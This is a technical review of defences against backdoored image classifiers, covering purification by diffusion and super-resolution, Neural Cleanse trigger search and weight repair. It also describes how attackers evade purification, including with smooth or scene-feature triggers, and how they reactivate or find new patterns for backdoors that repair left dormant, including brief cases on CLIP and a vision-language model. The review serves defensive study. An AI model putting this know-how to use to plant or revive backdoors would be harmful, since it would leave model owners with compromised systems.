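Randomised smoothing is a way of getting a guarantee against even the worst small change. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ per value and the winning label gets a share $p$ of the votes. Then no change to the image with an L2 norm below $R$ can alter the result:

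$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33. The defender estimates $p$ from a limited number of copies, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

With pixel values rescaled to between 0 and 1, a trigger that changes all 3,072 values by 6 levels has an L2 norm of about 1.3. The formula shows how consistent the votes on a clean image must be to rule it out:

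| Standard deviation of the noise | In levels out of 255 | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 99.99999% |
| 0.5 | 128 | 99.5% |
| 1 | 255 | 90.4% |

None of these is easy to reach. With the weakest noise, the defender would have to classify tens of millions of copies to confirm the share. The strongest noise is as large as the whole range from black to white and would leave few small photographs recognisable. The noise in the 2018 test had a standard deviation of about 0.045 on this scale, which was far too weak to support a guarantee of this size.

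A trigger's L2 norm also grows with the size of the image. Changing pixel values by the same 6 levels in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives a norm of 9.1, though the trigger is no easier to see. Tajalli and colleagues measured the norms of several triggers on Tiny-ImageNet. A radius of 1.3 would cover BppAttack, at 1.04, but not WaNet's slight warp, at 4.94.

With a smoothed classifier, making a trigger small does conflict with making it robust. If the clean image has a guaranteed radius of more than 1.3, the trigger cannot change its label. But the guarantee covers only the stability of the vote, and a triggered image can also have a stable vote for the target label, with a smaller radius. A defender who sees only the triggered image therefore cannot use the guarantee to tell which label is right.

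### Shrinking the image and enlarging it again

Defenders have mostly settled for methods that work without a guarantee. In *Lite-BD*, Miah and Bi (2026) compared ten of them on CIFAR-10, pairing most with an operation meant to reverse the damage to the image, such as blurring with sharpening or rotating by 15 degrees with rotating back. They tested each on 100 images and five attacks, including WaNet and BppAttack. Shrinking the image to half its size and enlarging it again reduced attack success most on average, followed by blurring and sharpening. With only 100 images, the order of methods with similar scores could easily change in another test.

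Shrinking an image to half its size blends neighbouring pixels, which removes the finest patterns much as a blur does. Ordinary interpolation would leave the image soft when it is enlarged again, so Miah and Bi used a super-resolution network, which adds plausible detail learned from other photographs. The network has not learned the trigger, so it should not restore it.

On 1,000 images per attack, this step cut WaNet's success rate from 100% to 6.6% and BppAttack's from 100% to 2.4%. It barely affected the smooth trigger that Zeng and colleagues had designed to avoid high frequencies, which still succeeded 94.4% of the time, or the broad stripes of SIG, which succeeded 95.3% of the time. Wide stripes also keep most of their effect after blurring in the calculation above.

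The second stage of Lite-BD is for such cases. If the model's prediction doesn't change after the first stage, the defence splits the image into bands of spatial frequency, removes one band at a time and classifies the image again. If removing a band changes the prediction, the defence assumes the trigger is in that band and leaves it out. If this happens with several bands, it leaves out the one with the highest frequency, because that degrades the image least. With both stages, the attack success rate fell to 11.1% for the smooth trigger and 22.6% for SIG.

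This procedure needs only the model's predictions, but it treats any changed prediction as evidence of a trigger. A clean image can also change its label when it loses detail, and the defence then keeps the wrong label. This is probably one reason average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.3% to 88.2%.

### Rebuilding the image with a generative model

In purification, the defender has a generative model redraw the picture. Because the model was trained on ordinary photographs, the defender expects it to reproduce the subject, such as a cat, but leave out the trigger.

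The simplest such model is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into fewer numbers and rebuilds it from them. A masked autoencoder is given only part of an image and fills in the rest. BDMAE, a defence from 2023, uses one to repaint regions that it flags as possibly containing a trigger. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested BDMAE on CIFAR-10. After the repainting, a pasted patch succeeded 0.7% of the time, but WaNet's warp still succeeded 57.3% of the time and a faint cartoon overlay 97.0%. A trigger spread over the whole image leaves no single region to repaint. BDMAE's output also scored best on PSNR and SSIM in most of the tests, partly because it left so much of the image unchanged, including the trigger.

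Most newer methods use a diffusion model. *BDFirewall* and several others follow the same basic steps:

1. The defender mixes the image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $z$. After $t$ steps, the result is $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ starts close to 1 and shrinks as $t$ grows.
2. A network trained on ordinary photographs estimates the noise in $x_t$.
3. The defender subtracts a small part of that estimate, adds a little fresh noise and has the network estimate again, repeating this until the count returns to zero.
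4. The classifier receives the finished picture.

Analysis of the simple classifier suggests that the denoising removes the trigger as well as restoring the picture, whereas papers usually say that the noise destroys the trigger. To make a fitted trigger of 6 levels hard to detect, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 333 levels, which would also wipe out the photograph. At any practical strength, the noise leaves plenty of evidence of the trigger in step 1. That evidence disappears in steps 2 and 3, when the network treats the faint pattern as noise and removes it. This should work better on fine, unnatural patterns than on those that look like part of a picture.

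*BDFirewall* (2025) supports this. It presents a three-stage defence and also tests the last stage alone, which is 20 steps of noise and denoising. Before this processing, all five triggers below succeeded at least 89% of the time on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | Attack success after 20 steps | Triggered images given their correct label |
|---|---|---|
| BppAttack (fewer colours) | 1.0% | 83.0% |
| WaNet (slight warp) | 1.4% | 84.5% |
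| Blended (watermark) | 53.1% | 39.4% |
| BadNets (pasted patch) | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| SIG (stripes) | 98.9% | 1.0% |

The two triggers that people find hardest to see were the easiest to remove. The researchers also ran all three stages without the denoising at the end. WaNet's success rate fell to 0.1%, so noise alone did stop a trigger here, unlike in 2018. But the model recognised only 45.9% of the triggered images correctly, compared with 84.4% when the denoising was included. Leaving out the denoising raised BppAttack's success rate from 1.3% to 29.7%.

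### ZIP and SampDetox

Two earlier diffusion methods are the usual points of comparison. One is ZIP, which Shi, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*. ZIP transforms the image, usually by blurring it, before diffusion begins. Shi and colleagues noted that classifying the blurred image directly lowers the attack success rate but also lowers clean accuracy, so ZIP uses the blurred copy to guide a diffusion model, which supplies the missing detail. "Zero-shot" means the defender needs no examples of the attack.

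Strong noise removes more triggers but also more of the picture, so other researchers tried to apply it only where needed. In *Salient Conditional Diffusion for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks*, May, Tatro and colleagues (2023) used stronger noise on the pixels that a saliency map marked as most important. In *SampDetox*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024) used two passes. The first applies light noise to the whole image (20 steps by default), which is enough for faint triggers. The second applies much stronger noise (120 steps by default) where the cleaned picture differs sharply from the original, because those places may contain a visible trigger.

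Later papers have retested both methods, with widely different results. After ZIP cleaned the images, attacks using a pasted patch on CIFAR-10 succeeded 0.9% of the time in tests by Yu and colleagues, who used a patch two pixels wide, and 100% of the time in tests by Miah and Bi, who used one six pixels wide. Miah and Bi suspected that a diffusion model can rebuild the larger patch. That cannot be the whole explanation, because results also differed between papers that both used a patch three pixels wide. The success rate after ZIP was 81.1% in *BDFirewall* but 5.6% in *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026).

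The tests agree more closely on invisible triggers, though not perfectly. ZIP reduced WaNet's success rate to 5.4%, 9.1% or 32.2%, depending on the paper. Only one of these comparisons included ISSBA's hidden string, and ZIP reduced its success rate to 1.4%. Each paper trained its own backdoored models, with different architectures and poisoning rates, and these differences can make the same defence look strong or weak.

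*BadToken* (2025) tested ZIP on a model that gives text answers about images. The defence weakened the backdoor but did not eliminate it, and patch triggers in particular often reappeared in the restored images.

### The tests of 2026

Miah and Bi ran the widest recent test of invisible triggers. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy averaged over all ten attacks in their study. The Lite-BD results use the better of the two super-resolution networks they tried.

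| Trigger | No defence | ZIP | SampDetox | Lite-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 100% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| BppAttack | 100% | 4.7% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| LIRA | 100% | 10.2% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| Poison Ink | 99.8% | 5.7% | 4.6% | 14.8% |
| Smooth trigger (Zeng and colleagues) | 99.7% | 74.8% | 40.0% | 1.6% |
| *Clean accuracy* | 93.3% | 87.9% | 77.9% | 88.2% |

All three defences work against the first four triggers. The smooth trigger defeats ZIP and partly defeats SampDetox, as one would expect if blurring keeps coarse patterns and a diffusion model treats them as part of the scene. Lite-BD's 1.6% is much lower than the 11.1% in its own smaller test, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

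The same study's traffic-sign results are hard to use. For LIRA with Lite-BD, 80.4% of triggered signs reportedly received their correct label and 51.5% received the target label. Both figures could be true only if about a third of the test signs already belonged to the target class.

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues published a newer comparison along with their own method, SemPurify. It first runs the suspect image through a tagging model, which produces words such as "church" and "sky" and numerical features. It then blurs the image and redraws it with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, guided by the blurred copy, the words and the features. The researchers assume that the trigger does not fool the tagging model, because an attacker who poisons the classifier has no influence over a separate model. In their example, a patch that made the classifier label a picture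 of a church as a dog did not add "dog" to the tags.

The table shows their results for WaNet with 5% of the whole training set poisoned. The times are for larger photographs (256 by 256 pixels) on one powerful graphics processor. DataElixir is a diffusion method from 2024 that first checks whether an image is poisoned. ShrinkPad is the shrinking and padding method that Li and colleagues proposed in 2021.

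| Defence | Success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Success, traffic signs | Clean accuracy, traffic signs | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 88.5% | 99.9% | 98.1% | – |
| ShrinkPad | 13.2% | 58.4% | 3.0% | 62.8% | 0.005 |
| BDMAE | 57.3% | 86.3% | 14.6% | 97.3% | 0.21 |
| ZIP | 9.1% | 58.8% | 14.5% | 68.4% | 1.04 |
| DataElixir | 2.8% | 87.6% | 56.1% | 95.0% | 15.3 |
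| SampDetox | 0.5% | 76.9% | 7.2% | 48.4% | 12.2 |
| SemPurify | 1.4% | 83.1% | 5.7% | 81.6% | 0.51 |

No method does well in every column. DataElixir keeps clean accuracy high because it leaves an image unchanged when it detects no problem, but it failed to stop more than half of the triggered signs. SampDetox removes the trigger but makes the classifier misread about half the signs. SemPurify has the best balance, but it lowers a traffic-sign classifier's accuracy from 98% to just over 80%. An owner would be unlikely to accept that loss as a precaution against an attack that may never happen.

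The loss in clean accuracy depends on which trigger the model has learned, even though the clean test images do not contain it. When the trigger was a faint noise overlay instead of the warp, SemPurify's clean accuracy on signs was 93.7% and the attack succeeded 0.2% of the time.

An experiment on larger photographs shows the method's trade-off between removing the trigger and preserving the image. When guided only by the words, Stable Diffusion could generate most of the detail itself, and WaNet succeeded 0.4% of the time, with clean accuracy of 65.8%. Guidance from the numerical features alone kept the output closer to the original, with 1.8% attack success and 82.4% clean accuracy. For WaNet, using both gave lower clean accuracy than using the features alone, but the combination did better against some other attacks.

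Yu and colleagues also tested an attack on CLIP, the model that matches pictures with descriptions. The attack uses an invisible perturbation as its trigger and is called BadCLIP, like the different attack in the sticker experiments. On a set of everyday objects, ShrinkPad alone cut its success rate from 98.3% to 0.9%. On photographs of cats and dogs, the attack still succeeded 47.9% of the time after ShrinkPad and 3.2% after SemPurify, which also lowered clean accuracy from 96.0% to 93.4%. The perturbation's fragility evidently varies between settings, even with the same type of model.

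TRIM, a method by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, cuts the picture into regions, repaints them one at a time and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. It then repaints every region that changed the prediction, except for large ones, which are probably the main object or the background. On CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the success rate of Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack from 98.1% to 16.3%, which was TRIM's weakest result. We can learn little about invisible triggers from these results, because the main tests, including the one on a blended trigger, used patterns only three pixels wide. A warp or a hidden string covers the whole image, so repainting one small region would leave most of it in place.

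### The cost of cleaning every image

A defender who doesn't know which images carry a trigger has to purify all of them. Half a second per image is tolerable for a service that handles occasional uploads, but a car that reads signs from a video stream has to classify images many times a second. SemPurify also uses about 5.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than three times as much as ZIP. TRIM takes 5.9 seconds to repaint each region with a diffusion model, and a typical photograph in its tests had about 50 regions. It saves its results for regions it has already checked, but after 1,000 photographs it still had to repaint 28% of regions.

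Published times don't reliably show which method is faster. In tests by Yu and colleagues, SampDetox took 12 times as long as ZIP. In *BDFirewall*, SampDetox took 0.4 seconds for a single image and ZIP took 7.5. For a batch of 64 images, however, ZIP was three times as fast as SampDetox because it can pack 64 small images into one large one. Lite-BD, which doesn't use diffusion, averaged 0.05 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 1.7 for ZIP and 6.2 for SampDetox.

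### An attacker who expects the cleaning

These comparisons all test purification against existing attacks, which other researchers designed without the tested defence in mind. They don't show how well purification would work against an attacker who knew about it. Abbasi and colleagues warned in 2025 that triggers built to survive transformations can get around purification, and called for tests against attackers who adapt.

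Simpler kinds of preprocessing have held up poorly against attackers who adapt to them. Attackers who trained on shrunken or compressed triggers regained most of the success they had lost to ShrinkPad and JPEG. An attacker doesn't even need a new method to get past ZIP, because the smooth trigger from 2021 already survives it three times out of four.

Diffusion may be harder for an attacker to prepare for, because it adds fresh noise each time and redraws the picture instead of applying a fixed filter. To survive, a trigger has to look to the diffusion model like a normal part of a photograph. In the extreme case, the trigger is an ordinary feature of the scene. *BDFirewall* failed against a model trained to mislabel green cars, because a green car is a normal thing for a purifier to redraw. It is not known whether a faint pattern could also survive. Such a pattern is still clearly detectable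 after the noise is added, so an attacker would have to find one that the redrawing does not remove.

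## Does defeating the trigger remove the backdoor from the model?

Purifying an image before classification does not change the model. TRIM, the repainting method of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, cut the success rate of pasted patches and watermarks to between 0.34% and 6% in most of its tests on additional datasets. But anyone who can send the same model an image with the trigger and skip the cleaning still gets the target label. Some methods that Yu and colleagues review purify the training images instead, which changes the resulting model. An owner who downloaded a finished model has no training images to purify, so they have to find the backdoor in the model itself and remove it.

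### Searching a model for a shortcut

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard search method. It works because a backdoor lets a small change make the model assign the target label to any image. For example, a sticker of four by four pixels, which changes only 16 pixels, might make a backdoored model read any sign as "Ahead only". Without a backdoor, a change that makes the model read every kind of sign as "Ahead only" normally has to be much larger.

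The defender treats each label $t$ in turn as the suspect and looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that minimise:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\sum_{x} \ell\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta),\,t\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The sum of these values, $\lVert m\rVert_1$, is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The defender adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the model assigns the suspect label to more than 99% of clean images once the pattern is added.

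After searching every label, the defender looks for one with an unusually small mask, using an anomaly index:

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{\big|\,\lVert m\rVert_1 - \text{median}\,\big|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. If the median mask size is 64 and the denominator is 13, a label that needs a mask of size 16 has an index of (64 − 16)/13, or about 3.7. The method flags any label with a small mask and an index above 2.

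In 2019, all six models with visible triggers scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. The search also flagged 23 labels that were not backdoor targets in a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels. A full search of that model took 5.2 hours. The defender needs correctly labelled images and access to the model's weights, but not the poisoned data.

The pattern the search finds can differ from the attacker's trigger. For a white square of 16 pixels on traffic signs, the recovered mask had a size of 14.7 and lay in the same place. But in a face-recognition model with a Trojaning backdoor, the attacker's trigger had a size of 3,481, while the recovered one had a size of only 311 and lay in a different part of the image. Both activated the backdoor, so there was evidence by 2019 that a backdoor can respond to patterns its attacker never used.

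### Where the search failed in 2019

Li and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on traffic-sign models backdoored with their two types of invisible trigger, hidden text and norm-limited patterns. They varied the scope of the attack as well as the trigger.

| Trigger | Labels flagged when the trigger worked on all classes (true target: 28) | Labels flagged when it worked on one class (true target: 7) | Highest anomaly index with a trigger for every class |
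|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | not reported | 0, 1, 2 | 1.37 |
| L2-limited | 28 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.80 |
| L0-limited | 0, 28 | 0, 1 | 1.22 |
| L∞-limited | 11, 28 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.57 |

Neural Cleanse found the true target of all three norm-limited triggers when they worked on images of any class. It missed the target when the trigger worked only on one source class, although those attacks succeeded 94% to 97% of the time. It did raise an alarm, but over the wrong labels, and an owner who repaired only those labels would have left the backdoor in place. With a different trigger for each of the 43 classes, it flagged nothing. (For two of the triggers, the paper prints identical accuracy and success figures in the all-class and every-class tests, so one set is probably a copying mistake.)

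The number of source classes and target labels a backdoor covers explains much of this. The search looks for one change that moves images of every class to the suspect label. A backdoor that works on only one source class creates no such change, because the other 41 classes have no shortcut to that label. When every label has a shortcut, none stands out from the median.

Visible triggers can escape detection in the same way. Wang and colleagues added a separate visible trigger for each of several labels in a traffic-sign model and found that the anomaly index became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 labels had triggers. The search for patterns still worked, and training the model to ignore all 43 recovered patterns cut average attack success to 2.83%. For backdoors that affect only images from one source class, they searched each pair of source and target classes separately, which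 worked in a test on handwritten digits. With 43 signs, this requires 1,806 searches instead of 43. Li and colleagues did not try the pairwise search on their triggers.

Invisibility also matters because the mask counts pixels rather than visible change. Raising every pixel of a mid-grey 32 by 32 image by ten levels needs a mask value of about 0.08 per pixel, or 81 in total, five times the total for the white square. A faint pattern over the whole image can therefore have a large mask total. The search still detected the L2 and L∞ triggers because it found patterns with smaller totals that had the same effect.

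*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports an attack that also escaped detection, with an anomaly index below 2 on three datasets. Purification with DataElixir only reduced the attack's success rate, from 98.3% to 78.3% on the CIFAR-10 version and from 72.4% to 51.2% on a set of ImageNet photographs.

### Triggers that change with the image

Li and colleagues expected ISSBA to defeat a search for one shared pattern because its pixel changes vary from image to image. In their 2021 tests, the search recovered patterns resembling the trigger from models backdoored with a pasted or blended square, but meaningless shapes from ISSBA models, which also had a lower anomaly index.

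ISSBA also did well against three other defences. STRIP lays other pictures over a suspect image and checks whether the model's prediction stays unusually constant. SentiNet looks for a region that determines the prediction in many different images. DF-TND applies one computed perturbation to many images and checks which label's score rises most. All three work best when one trigger affects every image in the same way.

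Variation cannot fully explain why ISSBA survived pruning, because it survived on both ImageNet and faces, even though its trigger behaved much like a fixed pattern on faces. After the researchers removed 20% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, ISSBA still succeeded more than 95% of the time, while the blended square succeeded less than 10% of the time. They suggest that a complicated trigger uses many of the neurons that clean images need, whereas a simple one uses a few separate neurons. That could also be true for faces, but they did not check which neurons the trigger used.

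Abbasi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2025 survey, which rates reverse-engineering as effective against reusable patches but weak against sample-specific triggers.

### Repairing the weights

Repair changes the model so that it labels triggered images correctly. All the common methods need access to the model's weights and some images the defender trusts.

Fine-tuning, the simplest method, continues ordinary training on clean images. It often does little, because clean images don't correct the model's response to the trigger. In the 2019 tests, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models for one pass through a tenth of the training data, or all of it for one small dataset. The four models with white-square triggers still gave the target label more than 93% of the time. In the two Trojaning models, the attack's success rate fell to 10.9% and 0%. Those backdoors depend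 on a few strongly amplified neurons, which a little retraining can reset.

A defender who has recovered a pattern can unlearn it by adding it to clean images, keeping their correct labels and fine-tuning the model on them. Unlearning reduced the success rate of the original triggers to between 0% and 6.7% in all six models, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Li and colleagues argued in 2019 that unlearning could not remove their invisible triggers, because Neural Cleanse does not recover the exact pattern. They did not test this, and results from the Trojaning models are evidence against it. The patterns recovered from those models looked nothing like the original triggers, yet unlearning them cut the originals' success rates to 3.7% and 0%.

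Fine-pruning, introduced in 2018, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the remaining network. But the model may need those neurons to classify clean images, and Wang and colleagues found that fine-pruning quickly ruined the accuracy of their traffic-sign model. They instead pruned the neurons that responded most to the recovered pattern. In one Trojaning model, pruning 30% of the neurons in one layer cut the recovered pattern's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested only the recovered pattern would have thought the repair had worked.

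Distillation trains the suspect model to imitate a trusted one, the teacher. Neural attention distillation (NAD) compares the two models' attention maps, which show where in the image each layer responds most strongly, and adjusts the suspect model until its maps match the teacher's. The teacher should not react to the trigger, so the suspect model learns to ignore it.

Recent repair methods can suppress an invisible trigger almost completely. Abad and colleagues tested NAD and BAN in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. BAN, a 2024 method, fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons in the most harmful way. On CIFAR-10, WaNet's trigger, a slight warp of the image, succeeded 8.6% of the time after BAN and 10.4% after NAD, about the same as random guessing among ten classes.

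Both tests favoured the defender. The warp had succeeded only 60.3% of the time before the repair, so the backdoor was already weak. BAN used only 5% of the training data, but the NAD teacher was a model trained on the whole unpoisoned dataset. An owner with such a teacher could use it instead of repairing the suspect model.

### A dormant backdoor

A low success rate after repair shows that the original trigger no longer works. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) looked for what remained of the backdoor in repaired models. They identified the neurons most involved in the backdoor and measured how these responded to triggered images, on a scale where a clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1. Repaired models kept high scores even when the trigger's success rate was near zero.

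Some of that similarity is expected, because a repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights and a clean model does not. The stronger evidence is that the researchers could reactivate the backdoor by adding one small computed change to the original trigger. This worked whether they had full access to the repaired model, saw only its output scores, or used surrogate models they had repaired themselves. They tested nine attacks, including ISSBA and WaNet, and eight defences.

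### Finding another pattern that works

Abad and colleagues asked in 2026 whether patterns unrelated to the original trigger could activate the same backdoor. They began by estimating how the trigger changes the model's features, here the 512 numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. They averaged the features of correctly classified clean images, did the same for triggered copies of those images, and took the difference:

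$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert_2}$$

The result, $d$, is a direction in feature space. To check it, the researchers took a model whose backdoor trigger is a pasted patch and moved the features of 100 clean images along $d$, without changing any pixels. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to 90% when the features moved 60% as far as the real trigger moves them, and to nearly 100% when they moved the full distance.

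They then searched for pixel changes that produce the same shift. For each image $x$, the search looks for a nearby image $x'$ that maximises:

$$-\,\ell\big(f(x'),\,t\big) + \beta\,\langle \varphi(x'),\,d\,\rangle, \qquad \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\varphi(x')$ denotes the image's features, and the angle brackets measure how far these extend along $d$. The first term favours the target label, the second favours reaching that label by moving the features along $d$, as the trigger does, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The search takes 200 small steps and uses the model's gradients, so whoever runs it needs the model's weights.

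The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, two architectures (ResNet-18 and VGG-19) and four attacks, with 5% or 10% of the whole training set poisoned. With changes of up to 32 levels per pixel value, the new patterns succeeded 63% to 100% of the time before any repair. The next table shows the results after repair for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | New patterns after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | New patterns after NAD |
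|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended (watermark) | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet (slight warp) | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

According to the paper's introduction, the new patterns succeeded over 90% of the time after defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to the level of random guessing. No figure in this table reaches 90%, so the claim may refer to a third repair, in which the defender knows the original trigger and makes the model unlearn it. Abad and colleagues show the results of that repair only as graphs, and describe the new patterns as often still highly effective after it. The repair did not fully remove the input-aware trigger.

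They also tried unlearning the new patterns, then searched again. On CIFAR-10, fresh patterns limited to 8 levels succeeded at least 95% of the time in both architectures for the patch, the watermark and the warp. However, even the patterns used in the unlearning still worked at least 95% of the time, so the unlearning had little effect, and the results are little evidence of what a stronger repair could do.

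### Are the new patterns just adversarial examples?

Anyone with a model's weights can usually compute a small change to an image that makes the model give a chosen wrong label, whether or not it has a backdoor. Liao and colleagues' stronger patterns, shared across images, usually fooled a clean model too, and a pattern is easier to find when it only has to work on one image. Fooling a model with changes of up to 32 levels is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor survived.

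The obvious control is to run the same search on models that never had a backdoor. Abad and colleagues tested their clean models only with the original triggers, which succeeded no more often than chance. This shows that the clean models had not learned those triggers, but it doesn't show how often the search would have succeeded on them.

A comparison within the backdoored models also fails to separate the two explanations. The researchers ran a standard targeted attack that aims only for the target label and ignores $d$. On ResNet-18, with changes of up to 32 levels, it did slightly better than the guided search in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and backdoor attack and tied in the other, so the guidance is not needed to reach the target label. For the patch on Tiny-ImageNet, for example, the standard attack succeeded 93.2% of the time and the guided search 89.5%.

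The guided search was meant to show which route the patterns take. The guided patterns lined up with $d$ more closely than the standard ones, and more so as $\beta$ increased. But the search optimizes for that alignment, so this result mainly shows that the search worked. The direction is also not specific to the backdoor, since moving along $d$ strongly raises the target label's score. An ordinary adversarial example aimed at that label would probably move partly the same way. The researchers could have tested this by comparing how far such examples move along the corresponding direction in a clean model.

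One result does suggest that the planted backdoor matters. With changes of at most 8 levels on Tiny-ImageNet, the standard attack succeeded 91.5% of the time on the model with the watermark backdoor but only 10.7% on the one with the input-aware backdoor. Such a large gap between models with the same architecture and data would be surprising if the patterns exploited only the general weakness of image classifiers. However, the input-aware model trains jointly with a trigger generator, which could make it harder to fool for other reasons.

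The new patterns may not be invisible either. Their SSIM scores are between 0.16 and 0.28, compared with about 0.94 for WaNet. Abad and colleagues count them as imperceptible because their LPIPS scores stay below 0.5, a threshold that a visible sticker would also meet. Both scores stay nearly the same when the permitted change grows from 8 levels to 32, so they may reflect something other than the patterns.

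### Repair that holds up afterwards

In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give better-controlled evidence that repair leaves something behind. They tested models repaired by methods based on reconstructing the trigger, pruning sensitive neurons or training on adversarial perturbations. They then applied a retuning attack, which trains the repaired model for a few more epochs on data that includes a few poisoned samples. In most cases, the original attack's success rate went back above 80%. Clean models given the same treatment largely resisted, so the repaired models must have kept something that made the backdoor easy to relearn.

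An outsider normally cannot retrain someone else's model, but an owner who adapts a repaired model with new data from the internet might do the retraining for them. Zhu and colleagues also consider an attacker who can only submit images and see the model's outputs, and uses those outputs to compute a new perturbation for each image.

Their own repair method, BI-BAU, starts from adversarial training, which minimises:

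$$\min_{\theta}\;\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner search finds the perturbation $\delta$ that most harms the current model's predictions, and the training then teaches the model to give the correct label anyway. Because the search continues as the model changes, it can find one harmful pattern after another, which unlearning a fixed set of patterns cannot do. However, ordinary adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean images and may fix unrelated weaknesses instead of the backdoor.

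Zhu and colleagues therefore derive a condition for removing the backdoor completely. The training has to counteract what the model learned from the poisoned samples while interfering as little as possible with what it learned from clean ones. In practice, the perturbations should resemble the backdoor's features and leave the picture's main content intact. The defender does not know those features, so BI-BAU alternates between estimating the perturbations and updating the model. It needs a small set of clean images and can work without the target label.

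The BI-BAU paper reports that the method removes the backdoor almost completely across a wide range of attacks, keeps accuracy on clean images high, and keeps the attack success rate low even when an attacker tries to reactivate the backdoor. The tests include attacks whose effects on the model are hard to separate from those of normal learning, which earlier repairs handled badly. Other researchers have yet to test BI-BAU against an attacker who designs a backdoor to withstand it.
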